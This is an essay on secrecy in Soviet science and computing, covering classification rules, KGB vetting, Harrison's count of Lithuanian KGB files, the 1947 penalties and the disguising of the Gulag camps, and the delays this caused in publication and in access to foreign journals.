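# Secrecy in Soviet Science and Computing, and What It Cost

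## What was secret in Soviet science, and who enforced it?

Like other countries, the Soviet Union kept its weapons and military plans secret. It also kept secret much that other countries publish, including industrial accidents, accurate maps, many economic statistics and, for much of Soviet history, any research that the authorities had not yet released. The state owned almost the whole economy, so almost all business was government business, and the government published little of it. Between 1930 and 1941, the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees and published 3,990 of them, about one in eight. In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison quotes that count as one of the surprises scholars found when the archives opened.

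Before 1991 the defence ministries paid for about three-quarters of Russia's research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research and Development in Russia*. So for many Soviet scientists and engineers, secrecy was a condition of employment.

### Three homes for research

Most basic research took place in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences and its smaller sister academies in the Soviet republics. Applied research belonged to the industrial ministries, each of which ran the factories of one industry and had its own institutes and design bureaus. Universities and technical colleges did the rest, though they mainly taught. *Science Policy in the Soviet Union*, Cocks's 1980 survey for the US National Science Foundation, gives the proportions. The few per cent missing from the first two columns belong to factories.

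| | Scientific workers | Official research money | Fundamental research (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academies | 9% | 8% | 67–79% |
| Ministries | 58% | 80% | 8–23% |
| Universities and colleges | 28% | 9% | 10–13% |

The ministries held the money. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), a RAND Corporation report for the US National Academy of Sciences, counts about thirty national industrial ministries, nine of which made weapons or their components. Each ministry was responsible for one class of product and had its own plan, budget and supplies. Deliveries from outside were unreliable and contracts did little to guarantee them, so designers avoided suppliers they did not already know, and it made sense for a ministry to make as much as it could itself. Alexander reports a Russian saying that dealings between ministries were harder than negotiations between hostile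 countries. The division of products could be awkward. For example, the Ministry of Radio Industry built computers, but the integrated circuits came from the Ministry of Electronics Industry.

Some bodies stood above the ministries. The Military-Industrial Commission could bind all the parties to a weapons project with a single decision. On the civilian side, the State Committee for Science and Technology, established in 1965, had no direct authority over ministries. It relied mostly on persuasion and its influence over foreign contracts.

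According to Cocks, the early Soviet planners thought central control would end the duplication and secrecy they saw in capitalist industry, where rival firms hid their inventions from each other. They planned for one large institute to serve each branch of industry. The system they built eliminated rival firms, but its ministries became rivals instead.

### Nobody had a right to know

Higher authorities granted access to information post by post. In May 1927 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, resolved that officials should disclose secret matters "only to those for whom it is absolutely necessary to be informed". Harrison connects this rule with the habits of the Bolsheviks, who had been an underground party before they were a government. Two other rules accompanied it. A named person was responsible for each secret paper for as long as it existed, and only people who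 had already been vetted could handle such papers.

Compartmentalization is the division of secret work so that each person learns only what the task requires. Intelligence services everywhere practise it. In *Secrecy*, an essay on the Soviet defence industry, Harrison found from the archives that the state applied it to ordinary administration as well, and that superiors took a very narrow view of what people needed to know. The rule suits research badly because scientists often find out that they needed a result only after they have read it. Soviet scientists could not see another institute's report just because they had a hunch it might help.

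### The path of a report

The USSR Council of Ministers' *List of Information Comprising State Secrets*, issued by decree on 8 June 1947, had fourteen items and replaced a list from 1926. Item 11 made discoveries, inventions and experimental work "in all spheres of science, technology, and the national economy" state secrets until the work was complete and cleared for publication. Item 14 added anything else the Council might name.

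A 1947 edict of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet of the USSR, *Responsibility for Disclosure of State Secrets*, set the penalties. An official who disclosed a secret, where there was no treason or espionage, faced eight to twelve years in a labour camp. Sending a secret invention abroad carried ten to fifteen years. An official who lost a secret document faced four to six years, or up to ten if serious consequences followed. Military tribunals tried the cases. According to Harrison, Stalin brought in the law after some potentially valuable Soviet medical research had reached the West without authorisation. Ministers soon complained that they could not tell many of their officials about the new duties, because those officials lacked the clearance to read about them.

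A third text, the workplace Instructions of 1 March 1948, set the daily routine. It was a 47-page manual with nearly 30 more pages of forms. Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, reads it as the blueprint for Soviet offices over the next four decades. It required every enterprise to have a secret department, which was called the first department from 1965. The rooms needed strong locks and barred or shuttered windows. Our engineer's report went to a separate typing bureau, where typists could keep nothing in their desks overnight and had to hand in even spoiled sheets and the backing paper that protected the typewriter's roller. The secret department then registered the report, stored it, and issued it against a signature.

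*Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) uses the archives of the security police to show that these departments existed almost everywhere, including in bakeries, dairies and sewing factories, because secret papers could not be kept in the same file room as ordinary ones. The staff were generally not officers of the KGB, as the security police became in 1954, though many employees thought they were. The department reported to the director of the workplace, but the KGB inspected its work, had a say in who ran it, and often recruited informers there.

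The report also needed a grade of "secret", "top secret" or "of special importance". A national list of state secrets determined which information got which grade, and each ministry drew up its own list from it. That gave the ministries a good deal of discretion over what outsiders could see. Lezina found that, as late as 1983, ministries' lists included summary figures on fatal injuries at work and information on the latest achievements of science and technology.

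To read a secret document, a person needed a clearance that matched its grade, from Form 1 for the highest to Form 3 for the lowest. Form 4, added in 1965, did not need the KGB's approval. The personnel office collected an autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives, and the first department sent them to the KGB, which searched its files. Under the rules of 1972, the KGB could turn down returned emigrants and their families, people who kept in touch with relatives in capitalist countries, and anyone whose access it thought "undesirable". Nobody was allowed to tell applicants that the KGB had refused them, so managers had to make up another reason. Many people held clearances, but few held high ones. At a research institute for radio-measurement devices in Vilnius, 891 of the 1,997 employees had a clearance in 1987, and four of those were Form 1.

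In September 1954 an engineer at NII-88, a rocket institute outside Moscow, noticed that two copies of a report on testing a missile guidance system were missing from his briefcase. He waited a week before telling the secret department, which waited five more days before telling the KGB. A commission, required by the 1948 Instructions, concluded that the report contained nothing secret. But the report was stamped secret, so the search continued through the autumn and spread to at least three other institutes. Nobody ever found the copies. The case supports Siddiqi's argument that the rules protected the paper more than the information on it.

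An engineer who wanted to publish also needed approval from Glavlit, the censorship agency, which began work in 1922 and from about 1930 checked nearly everything before it went to print. Glavlit had its own list of forbidden topics, separate from the list of state secrets. The list grew from a few pages in the 1930s to 183 pages by 1987, and was itself secret. Authors and editors who could not consult it tended to assume that it banned more than it did, so in practice censorship went beyond the written rules. A Soviet science journalist who defected in 1966 estimated that Glavlit had a staff of 70,000 or more. This is only one person's estimate, but even a tenth of that number would be far more than the 46 censors the Russian Empire employed in 1917.

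### After Stalin

Some of this secrecy eased after Stalin died in 1953. At the party congress of February 1956, Anastas Mikoyan, once Stalin's deputy and trade minister, complained that the country's statistics were still kept in the chief statistician's safes, and an economic yearbook came out again that year. In 1960 the KGB's leaders conceded that its mass background checks often turned into an "empty formality" and decided to run fewer.

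The written secrecy rules, however, expanded. The government published its list of state secrets until 1956. From 1959 the list was itself secret, and it grew from 17 sections in 1956 to 146 in 1980. The workplace Instructions went through new editions in 1959, 1965, 1972 and 1987, and grew from 47 pages to 222. The longest edition came out under Mikhail Gorbachev, in the years of official "openness". By the mid-1980s the KGB ran up to 2.5 million checks a year. The defence industry remained top secret throughout. According to Lezina, the police had replaced mass repression with mass vetting. This was certainly milder, but scientists in defence institutes still could not read much more than before.

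In a January 1977 order, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, admitted that offices did not routinely review old classifications, so the volume of secret material kept growing, and that needless limits on the exchange of information were damaging the country's scientific and technical progress. This is strong testimony because the KGB had every reason to favor secrecy, but no measurement supports it. The new national list that Andropov wanted arrived almost four years later.

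### Secret from whom?

Soviet secrecy pointed in several directions at once, and they did not all have the same purpose or the same effect.

Officially, the secrecy was meant to keep information from foreigners, and American diplomats in Moscow read the 1947 decrees that way. Kohler (1947) cabled Washington that the list of secrets covered gold reserves and foreign trade, which the Soviet Union would have to report if it joined bodies such as the World Bank. Durbrow (1947) reported that a foreigner could now be charged with espionage for divulging even facts about industry, farming or transport.

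The Soviet state hid many things from the public that would have been of little military use to foreign governments, such as famines and the scale of the labour camps. Glavlit enforced this secrecy very effectively. Harrison searched the Russian books in Google's digital collection for the name "Glavlit" and found that it almost disappeared from print for half a century.

There was also departmental secrecy, in which one Soviet agency withheld information from another. In August 1948 the Finance Ministry, which was drawing up the budget, asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards the state was paying to maintain in its camps. The Interior Ministry refused, saying that too many people in the Finance Ministry and the banks would learn the figure. Ten years earlier, arms factories would not show the Red Army's artillery administration what its own guns cost to make,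 because they treated costs as a military secret. Harrison's explanation is that the factories were padding their prices. These disputes concern budgets and prices, so they do not prove that laboratories behaved the same way, but they do show that an agency could use the secrecy rules for its own convenience, even when no foreign enemy was involved.

Secrecy could also keep information from the people who needed it without keeping it from the enemy. In December 1936 Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief of Leningrad, complained to party secretaries from the city's defence factories that the people responsible for carrying out production programmes did not know what the programmes were, and that the enemy learned of them before the party did.

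### What secrecy could cost

The most obvious burden of secrecy was the time and paperwork needed to store, track, copy and clear secret documents. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* compares this burden to a tax on every transaction and puts it far above the level in modern democracies. The procedures could be absurd. In the summer of 1969, engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and had a report of about 350 pages typed in the ordinary way, not knowing that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. Their first department told them to copy the report out by hand so that the typists who handled secret documents could retype it. After pressure from the head of the enterprise, the department accepted a stamp on the back of every page instead.

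Secrecy can also lead one team to solve a problem that another has already solved. The CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985) blamed restricted communication for "duplication of effort despite central planning". A draft of the study, circulated with Meyer's *Unclassified Version of NIE on "The Future of Soviet Science"* (1985), adds that scientists were sometimes unaware of relevant work inside their own institute. The study rests on interviews with nearly a hundred American scientists, who mostly knew the Academy's physicists and chemists, so its evidence concerns the more open part of Soviet research. It does not count the duplicated projects.

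Secrecy made mistakes harder to catch because fewer people could read each result. The CIA listed errors from weak peer review among the effects of restricted communication, and Soviet scientists told Alexander that military cover made it easier to hide poor work.

Secrecy affected who did the research. Harrison argues from KGB files in Lithuania that vetting favoured loyalty over competence and removed people because of their relatives. Other scientists avoided secret work because it made foreign travel nearly impossible and publication difficult. Alexander thinks this was a serious problem but admits that his sources disagree about whether military scientists were worse than civilian ones. Military contracts also attracted good laboratories because they brought scarce equipment.

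Finally, secrecy can leave even leaders uninformed. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that before 1985 only two or three people had access to the figures on the military-industrial complex, and that other Politburo members did not. He had an obvious motive for saying so, having presided over the Soviet collapse, but Yuri Maslyukov, a leader of the Military-Industrial Commission under Gorbachev, also recalled that not all of the Politburo knew the summary defence figures and that typing pools were forbidden to copy them.

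All of these harms slow a country's own progress, but its lead over a rival also depends on how much its secrecy slows the rival. If two countries each advance ten steps a year, partly by reading each other's papers, and one turns secretive, both may slow down. Say the secretive country loses one step a year to paperwork and lost criticism, while the other, with less to copy, loses three. The secretive country then advances more slowly than before but pulls ahead by two steps a year. If the losses were reversed, it would fall behind at the same rate. Alexander made a similar comparison when advising the American government to restrict scientific information only where the gain from denying it to an adversary exceeds the damage to research at home. Departmental secrecy is the hardest to defend by this measure, since withholding information from other Soviet agencies slows the country's own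 progress.

It is hard to tell whether secrecy held Soviet science back, and by how much, because so much else was wrong at the same time. Factory managers were judged on the current year's output and avoided new technology "like the devil shies away from holy water", in the words of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, quoted by Cocks. Under Stalin, Party ideology suppressed or slowed whole fields, including biology and cybernetics. The country was poorer than its rival, put much of its talent into weapons, and had bad instruments and too few good computers, while Western export controls limited what it could buy.

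Several other causes can produce the same symptoms as secrecy. If two ministries each develop the same component, secrecy is a likely explanation when neither knew about the other's work, but they may have known and not trusted each other to deliver. Before 1949, there was also no consolidated national plan for research, and the planners who collected the institutes' separate plans did not try to weed out duplicates. Criticism can be lost without secrecy too. The CIA study mentions V. V. Belousov, an institute director who suppressed work on plate tectonics because he did not believe in it, and whom nobody could contradict.

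Comparing secret institutes with open ones does not solve this problem. The secret ones had first claim on people and materials, so they might have done better despite the secrecy, and a careless reader would credit the secrecy. Better evidence would come from a natural experiment, an event that changed the rules for some people and not for others, or at least from a sudden change in the rules while other conditions stayed much the same. Harrison treats the decrees of 1947 as an experiment of this sort. As fear of the new penalties spread through the ministries, officials stopped cooperating and began protecting themselves, and ordinary business slowed for a time before recovering.

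## How much working time did secrecy consume?

Nobody recorded how many hours Soviet employees spent looking after secret papers. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the archive of the Soviet Lithuanian KGB, which independent Lithuania opened to historians. Using the archive's catalogue, Harrison (2013) found in *Accounting for Secrets* that about a third of the surviving management files from 1954 to 1982 existed to keep track of other secret papers. That share is startlingly large, but it counts surviving files, so it is only limited evidence of how much working time secrecy consumed.

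### Counting the files

By April 2011 the Hoover Institution in California held 5,312 of the Lithuanian KGB's files on microfilm, a little over a million pages. The catalogue was electronic and described every file, so Harrison could sort the files by keyword. Catalogues of other Soviet archives are mostly on paper, and many do not describe individual files. Harrison set aside 1,880 case files, which often stayed open for decades and contained many personal papers from outside the KGB, and kept the 3,433 management files of instructions, plans and reports. He first picked out the files on armed resistance to Soviet rule, then those on handling secrets (ledgers of papers sent and received, inventories, inspection reports, certificates of destruction), and sorted the rest by subject.

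| | 1940–53 | 1954–82 | 1983–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management files | 1,992 | 1,003 | 438 |
| Tracking secret papers | 8% | 34% | 71% |
| Armed resistance | 76% | 8% | 2% |
| Police work | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Foreigners | 4% | 10% | 4% |

The middle column is the useful one, because a guerrilla war dominates the first and the 71% in the last is largely due to 249 ledgers from 1984 and 1985, when a normal year left two. Harrison suspects that the KGB filled many ledgers every year and burned them when their storage term ran out, and that the ones from 1984 and 1985 survived. If so, 34% is too low. But it could also be too high, because a certificate of destruction stays on file after the papers it lists are burned, so certificates will make up a large share of what remains in an archive that burned most of its papers.

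### Papers about papers

Harrison likens the handling costs of secrecy to a turnover tax because they arose every time a secret document changed hands. The sender recorded the document in one ledger and the recipient recorded it in another. A decree sent from Moscow to every district could require these entries hundreds of times. Unlike a real tax, this clerical work raised no revenue.

The ledgers and inventories were secret too, so later inventories had to list them. In June 1965 one lieutenant in the Lithuanian KGB's counter-intelligence branch handed his office's secret papers over to another. Their six-page deed of transfer, which was also secret, listed about 1,400 pages of documents in files and 13 volumes of correspondence ledgers, which came to 2,600 pages.

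If every batch of secret paper needs a third as many pages of records to track it, and those records are also secret, then 100 pages of business need 33 pages of records, which need 11 more, and so on. The total approaches 150 pages, a third of which are tracking records. American rules mostly prevented this during the Cold War. From Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, a reference to a classified document was not itself classified unless it revealed the secret.

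In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in or out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices, not counting its first department. That is roughly a thousand per employee, or four every working day. The next spring its inspectors warned that the load was growing and urged unit heads to write less. Harrison found no sign that anyone took specific measures.

### Is a third a lot?

For comparison, the US Defense, State and Justice departments spent $5.7 billion on protecting classified information in 2010. Harrison calculated that this was equal to 3.1% of their labour costs, which he put at $184.6 billion. That is about a tenth of the Lithuanian share. He also notes that London's police made headlines in 2006 for spending 5% of their budget on paperwork.

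The gap is probably real, but the factor of ten is uncertain because the comparison sets a share of files against a share of money. The American figure also dates from the computer age, and its denominator includes the pay of a great many soldiers whose work was not paperwork, which lowers the percentage. Harrison says that neither benchmark is completely satisfactory and that a proper one would need a close study of Western security agencies' office papers from the Cold War.

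Counting files probably overstates the time that tracking took, because entering an item in a ledger took minutes, while a report of the same length might take weeks to research and write. But if a packet arrived with a page missing, the recipient had to call colleagues together to draw up and sign a statement, which turned a few minutes' work into hours.

Harrison declines to apply the figure to the whole Soviet state because doing so would require three assumptions. The first is that the KGB was no more secretive than other agencies, which is hard to believe even though they all used the same tracking system. The second is that every activity produced paper at the same rate per hour of work, about which he writes, "The truth is we have no idea". The third is that the surviving files are typical of the lost ones. For research, the first assumption is the weakest. A KGB office produced mostly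 paper, whereas a laboratory also ran experiments, and the clerks in its first department did much of the logging. Scientists probably spent well under a third of their working time on secrecy.

### The camps that could not give their address

The penalties of 1947 provide a different kind of evidence, because they came suddenly and for reasons unrelated to most of the people they frightened. *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2012) traces their effect mainly through one file of letters from the Gulag, the Interior Ministry administration that ran the labour camps.

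Within days of the new law, the Gulag's leaders drew up their own list of secrets and put the camps' locations first. But each camp needed a name and an address to buy food and fuel, ship goods by rail and hold an account at the State Bank. In January 1949 the ministry told camps to identify themselves in non-secret letters only by a mailbox number.

By February the oil distributor in Moldavia was returning the camps' fuel orders. The orders had to be sent as secret documents because the delivery address was secret, and the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units. Orders for meat and grain came back for the same reason. By April the State Bank was refusing payments as well. It listed each camp's account under its full name, so it could not match a mailbox number to an account, and the camps could not give the bank their names because those were state secrets. A secret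 list matching names to numbers would not have helped, because the ministry's rules forbade anyone to extract information from a secret document. The head of a camp on the Volga pointed out that an ordinary business letter had the mailbox number and town on its envelope and the camp's real name on its letterhead, so anyone who had both had a state secret.

Officials then held meetings about how to disguise the camps. In May 1949 a Gulag official proposed asking the bank and the transport ministry what they could work with, which required his chief's permission. By September there were two proposals, to call every camp a "troop unit" or to call it a numbered "facility" of the ministry. The first went through several drafts. In January 1950 the ministry's finance staff noticed that troop units could not have overdrafts, and the camps owed the bank 10.6 billion rubles. In February a bank official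 added that everyone knew the bank did not fund troop units, so the disguise would give the camps away. The file contains no answer to either objection, and the ministry was still considering troop units in June. It adopted neither plan. One timber camp could not even get approval to replace its worn-out official seals. The ministry finally issued new rules on 27 February 1953, six days before Stalin died, and they kept the mailbox numbers.

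Meanwhile, supplies still reached the camps. Officials kept using the full names where they had to and told their superiors in writing, which made the superiors share the blame. One supply office asked permission to send the real names by secret courier until somebody settled the matter. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) puts the lost time at "many thousands of highly-paid hours", a judgement based on reading the letters, not a count.

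The episode is an imperfect natural experiment. There is no unaffected ministry to compare the Gulag with, and the complaints begin in 1949, after the order about mailbox numbers, so it is hard to separate the effects of fear of the law from those of a badly designed order. In 1950 the bank official advised copying the mailbox system that the defence industry already used. Defence plants had evidently found a way to pay their bills, so we can't assume that weapons institutes had the same trouble.

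Harrison claims only that the episode shows the direction of the effect. In his model a ruler chooses a level of secrecy, σ, and keeps

x − s(σ) − t(σ)

where x is what the economy could produce, s is what officials divert into unauthorised dealings, and t is the cost of doing authorised business. More secrecy reduces s, but by less and less, and raises t by more and more. The ruler does best at the point where a little more secrecy would save exactly as much as it cost. The camp letters show t rising. They do not show how much diversion the law prevented, so they cannot tell us whether Stalin had gone past the best point, even by his own lights.

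### Inside the institutes

For research workplaces, the only evidence is individual cases, such as the search for the reports lost at NII-88 and the dispute over the Paris exhibition report. At three or four pages an hour, copying out the Paris report by hand would have taken one person two or three weeks. But we know about both cases because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how much time secrecy took in an ordinary week.

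Siddiqi also describes routine secrecy procedures. Once offices had photocopiers, in the late 1970s, anyone who wanted to use one had to fill in a stack of forms declaring that the pages held no secrets. Before national holidays, the first department wrapped and sealed the copiers to prevent anyone from printing leaflets. When desktop computers arrived, it sealed the printers but not the computers, which used no paper. In 1987, an institute that designed civilian copying machines and had one small unit working on defence contracts had four separate units for secrecy: guards, a first department, a group to stop foreign agents listening to its telephone calls, and a bureau for classified communications. These examples don't show what percentage of working time secrecy took, but they do show that it took up time well beyond the weapons laboratories.

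### Who got a clearance

Secrecy also took time before work began, because employees had to wait for the KGB to vet them. In 1979 about 14,000 people in Lithuania, around 1% of the public-sector workforce, held clearance for top-secret papers, according to the historian Saulius Grybkauskas, whose figures Harrison uses. Including the lower grade of clearance, Harrison puts the total at roughly 27,000, or 0.8% of the population, about half the American proportion in 2011. Clearance was much more common at Lithuania's ten or so most sensitive sites, where about a quarter of the 16,000 employees had it in 1971.

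Some of these clearances had little to do with secrets. Secure plants got supplies first, so other enterprises wanted links with them, and managers from those enterprises needed a higher clearance just to visit. A 1963 review cut the number of posts requiring clearance in Lithuanian industry and science by 30%, which suggests that many posts had never needed it.

The KGB turned down about 7% of candidates in 1973 and again in 1981. In 2011 several American agencies refused between 0 and 1.2%, though the National Security Agency refused 8%. The Soviet rate understates how many people vetting excluded, since managers had little reason to put forward people who were sure to fail. Vetting could take so long that managers appointed the candidate before it was finished, then stalled when the KGB told them to remove him.

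The grounds for suspicion were mostly old. In December 1972 the KGB in the town of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising evidence. Only three of the 128 items against them concerned their current conduct, such as going to church or meeting foreigners without permission. The rest included a prosperous family before the war, a relative who had fled abroad, or a sentence served under Stalin. Harrison concludes that the KGB could not observe loyalty directly and so relied on poor proxies, which must have held back loyal people and let through disloyal ones with clean family histories.

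A second list from the same day, of ten people who were still in their jobs although the KGB had refused them clearance, complicates this a little. Five of the 28 items against them concerned their own current behaviour, a much higher share. They also averaged 14.2 years of education, against 12.5 for the 79. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if vetting was hardest on more able people.

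Harrison and Zaksauskienė (2014), in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, think such selection may have deprived the country of talent, but argue that the Soviet economy was designed to limit the damage by specialising in mass production, which people with basic training could run. I find that reassuring about factories but much less so about research, where a few unusual people can matter a great deal.

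### Was it all because of war?

Dmitry Fomin's *The Myth of Leviathan* (2024) attacks Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* on different grounds. Fomin, an economist in Novosibirsk, argues that Soviet secrecy came from military danger, not from Bolshevik habits or a dictatorship's wish to survive. If habits from the underground were the cause, he says, the 1920s should have been the most secretive years, yet the state published statistics freely then. It began to restrict them around 1932, when Japan had moved into Manchuria and Soviet military spending rose from 2.3% of national output to 8.2% in two years. It opened up again in about 1957, once the country had bombers and missiles that could reach America. Britain and Germany also hid their statistics during the Second World War, and much of the article is about wartime Britain.

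The point about the 1920s holds for published statistics, but less well for what happened inside offices. The need-to-know rule dates from 1927, well before the war scare of the 1930s, and the workplace rules and the list of state secrets kept growing for decades after 1957, when, according to Fomin, the danger had eased. Harrison also offers a partial answer in a passage that Fomin quotes, arguing that it matters little whether secrecy began with one-party rule or with outside pressure, because Soviet leaders did not distinguish the country's survival from their own.

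This dispute is about the motives for secrecy. Fomin does not discuss the file count or the camp letters, and an hour spent on a ledger is lost whatever the reason for keeping it. His argument is more relevant to what secrecy achieved. If it kept Western governments from learning about Soviet bombs and rockets, as he says it did, it may have contributed to the Soviet lead even while it slowed Soviet work.

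### The budget nobody could add up

A government can keep a number secret for so long that it no longer knows the number itself. The Soviet government put its defence budget for 1980 at 17.1 billion rubles, less than 3% of national output. A Stockholm peace research institute estimated 48.7 billion and the CIA 94 billion. According to Harrison, who worked from the papers of the arms-control negotiator Vitalii Kataev, the Soviet leaders had no true figure of their own.

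In November 1986, under Gorbachev, the party's Central Committee decided in principle to publish the real total of Soviet military spending, to win trust in arms negotiations. Officials added up what the armed forces paid and got a sum too small for anyone to believe. The armed forces bought weapons for far less than they cost to make, and subsidies covered the difference. These were scattered through other budgets and, probably, the central bank, where nobody could quickly trace them. One Central Committee secretary proposed inventing an acceptable figure instead. The leadership put the matter off for "2–3 years". In May 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4% of national output, but Western experts did not believe that either.

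Harrison blames secrecy, and it clearly played a part, since officials had hidden many of the subsidies on purpose. But planners set Soviet prices by decree, and those prices often reflected costs poorly, even for goods that were not secret. An open government with the same price system would also have struggled with the calculation, though critics could at least have told it that the answer was wrong.

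## What did restricted publication keep Soviet researchers from knowing?

Secrecy can also keep results from scientists for years, or permanently. In *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency, Parrott (1981) tried to establish how serious this problem was. He concluded that Soviet researchers lost or underused a large amount of useful information, both Soviet and foreign. Censorship was part of the reason, but he attributed most of the faults he described mainly to shortages of paper, foreign currency or copying machines, or to ministries that gained nothing by sharing.

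Parrott worked mainly from what Soviet information specialists published for one another. He also interviewed George Vladutz, an emigrant who worked at VINITI, the state institute that indexed and summarised the world's scientific literature, from 1956 to 1974. He covered only written channels, such as journals, books, unpublished reports, patents and equipment catalogues, and left conversation, job changes and teaching to a companion study. Most of his evidence concerns open research, so we can learn little from it about what people inside weapons institutes could read.

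### From manuscript to print

In the 1970s, a chemist needed a certificate that a paper contained no secrets before sending it to a journal. The director of the institute appointed three of its scientists or engineers to examine the manuscript, and if they were unsure, they consulted the rules held by the first department. Just before each issue of the journal went to press, a censor read all of it, which according to Vladutz usually took a week or two at most.

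Soviet journals often took longer than Western ones to publish papers. In 1965 the average article in a dozen Soviet biology journals appeared 12.4 months after the editors received it, compared with 6.9 months in a dozen Western journals. Soviet journals in spectroscopy, metallurgy and physical chemistry took 12 to 15 months in the late 1960s, about twice as long as their Western counterparts. At one powder-metallurgy journal the delay grew from 8.8 to 18.4 months in five years. Nobody had compiled figures for all fields, but Parrott thought the Soviet average was probably about a year, compared with seven or eight months in the United States.

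Censorship explains little of that gap, because the institute finished its review before the journal received the paper. The figures therefore leave out the time the review took. Soviet critics complained that the accompanying paperwork took a "significant period". Parrott has no measurement of this delay but judged it minor compared with the others.

His main explanation is that there were too few journals. In a 1961 world census, the Soviet Union had little more than a third as many scientific and technical serials as the United States, the only country with a research establishment of similar size. The Party also kept cutting the paper supply. In 1979 about 300 journals shrank, and the 11,000 tons of paper saved went to popular magazines, especially children's magazines. Editors added to the delays. Vladutz thought they relied on busy administrators as referees and spent too long repairing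 weak papers because rejecting them would offend the institutes that had sponsored them.

Parrott argues that the loss from these delays builds up, because each team starts from results that are already old. If an advance takes two years of work and the next team cannot begin until it has read about the last advance in print, each round takes 31 months with a seven-month wait and 36 with a twelve-month wait. The longer wait therefore slows research by about 14%. The true loss was probably smaller, since scientists also hear about results from colleagues before publication, though Parrott believes this happened less in the Soviet Union than in the West.

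Copies were scarce even after publication. The average print run of a scholarly book in science or technology fell from 5,100 in 1955 to 1,416 in 1975. In a survey reported in 1972, only 13.4% of specialists could get all the books they wanted from bookshops, and 22.1% could get none. Bookshops had little interest in such small editions and often didn't order them. This hurt provincial researchers most, and journals published outside the main scientific centres relied more heavily on research over five years old.

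### The cancer drug and the certificate

The secrecy certificate was a legacy of Stalin's last years. In 1937 Grigorii Roskin of Moscow University read an article about Chagas' disease, a South American infection, and wondered whether the parasite that causes it might also attack tumours. He and Nina Kliueva developed a treatment from this idea, and Time's *Medicine KR for Cancer* described it to American readers. In late 1946, the secretary of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences, V. V. Parin, gave American scientists samples of the drug and the manuscript of a book on the work.

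This leak led to the secrecy law of 1947. Abramkina recounts in *The 'KR' case* that the health minister lost his post, and that Kliueva and Roskin went before an "honour court" in June 1947 on charges of anti-patriotic and anti-state conduct. The minister went before one in August. The Party leadership dropped all the charges in October 1959. Honour courts were an old practice among tsarist army officers. Brigadina found that the government set them up in 82 ministries and agencies, so the warning extended well beyond medicine.

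The affair does not prove that secrecy deprived the world of a cancer treatment. According to *Nikolai Krementsov, The cure* (2003), a review of a history of the case, Roskin and Kliueva were outsiders to Soviet cancer research and had gone over the heads of the medical institutions that would normally have judged their work. But the idea for the treatment came from a published article about a foreign disease, and the new rules made such exchanges much harder.

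In July 1947 the Politburo ended the foreign-language editions of three Soviet scientific journals, saying they handed Soviet scientific achievements to foreign intelligence services. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* (Bukharin and Karpyuk, 2020) describes the Academy of Sciences' response. In the spring of 1948 its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, wrote to Stalin about a new rule that made any "large" work in modern physics a state secret without defining "large". About twenty papers on cosmic rays were ready for print and awaiting a decision. Vavilov argued that hiding them would achieve little, because physicists in several countries were using the same methods and making the same discoveries within months of each other. He also wrote that secrecy "practically eliminates deep criticism of new works". In the draft of a second letter, he proposed that a committee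 of leading experts decide what physicists could publish.

Bukharin and Karpyuk think the first letter had no effect. Writing it was brave, since Vavilov's brother Nikolai, a famous biologist, had died in prison in 1943. Kojevnikov (1996) adds that Vavilov sometimes worked quietly against decisions he promoted in public, so his official speeches are a poor guide to what the Academy was doing.

The Academy got further in 1951. That August its publishing council discussed making authors certify that they were fully responsible for any secrets in their manuscripts. One member warned that "this piece of paper will kill the author for his flippancy". Another predicted that only desperate people would go on writing. Under the rules adopted in October, authors had to confirm in writing that they knew the 1947 list of state secrets, but institutes in history, languages, economics and law could now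 approve most of their own work without a secrecy examination. In physics, chemistry, biology, geology and engineering, the fields that mattered to Soviet technology, even the summary of a thesis still needed that examination.

The examinations did not stop scientists from publishing. In 1950 the Academy printed 64% more physics and mathematics than it had planned, but only about a third of its planned economics and law. Mathematicians kept citing foreign colleagues until about 1952. We can't tell from these figures what the scientists left out or which papers they never submitted.

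Controls on sending work abroad tightened again much later. According to Levin's *Anatomy of a Public Campaign*, new regulations in the mid-1980s required even articles with no classified content to appear in a Soviet journal before the authorities would clear them for publication abroad. If the journal took a year to publish an article, its author would wait at least that long for foreign readers to see it and criticize it.

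### How a foreign journal reached its reader

Soviet scientists could easily find out what foreigners had published. VINITI's *Abstracts Journal* compared well with the best Western services, and by 1975 it took 3.8 months to index and summarise an article, down from eight or nine in 1960. In a survey of Moscow scientists and engineers, no more than 8% were dissatisfied with such guides, but 70% were dissatisfied with the supply of the papers themselves.

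Some foreign journals went straight to Soviet libraries and institutes after censors at the central post office had checked them. For many others, VINITI bought a single copy, secret police officials based there cut out anything they considered subversive, and VINITI reprinted the rest for subscribers. It copied about 500 journals this way in 1970, and Soviet critics said the process delayed them by at least six months. Copying saved scarce foreign currency as well as keeping out unwelcome ideas, so secrecy was only partly responsible for the delay.

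In 1974 the Soviet Union joined the international copyright convention and could no longer copy whole journals without permission. The American journal *Science* agreed to let VINITI keep copying it for about $5,500 a year, which covered 700 to 800 subscriptions. At the ordinary price, 800 subscriptions would have cost about $72,000. Most other publishers apparently refused, and the government provided no extra foreign currency to buy originals. Between 1975 and 1977 the Academy's main library cancelled more than 900 foreign subscriptions.

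Access got worse because of the cancellations, just as one form of censorship mostly ended. This suggests to me that money mattered more than the censors, at least for scientific journals. But political control made the shortage harder to fix. The Academy planned to copy single articles on request, which the convention allowed, but it never bought the machines. Parrott thinks it probably lacked the foreign currency. Anyone who wanted to buy a copier also needed approval from the Interior Ministry, again for fear of uncensored political writing.

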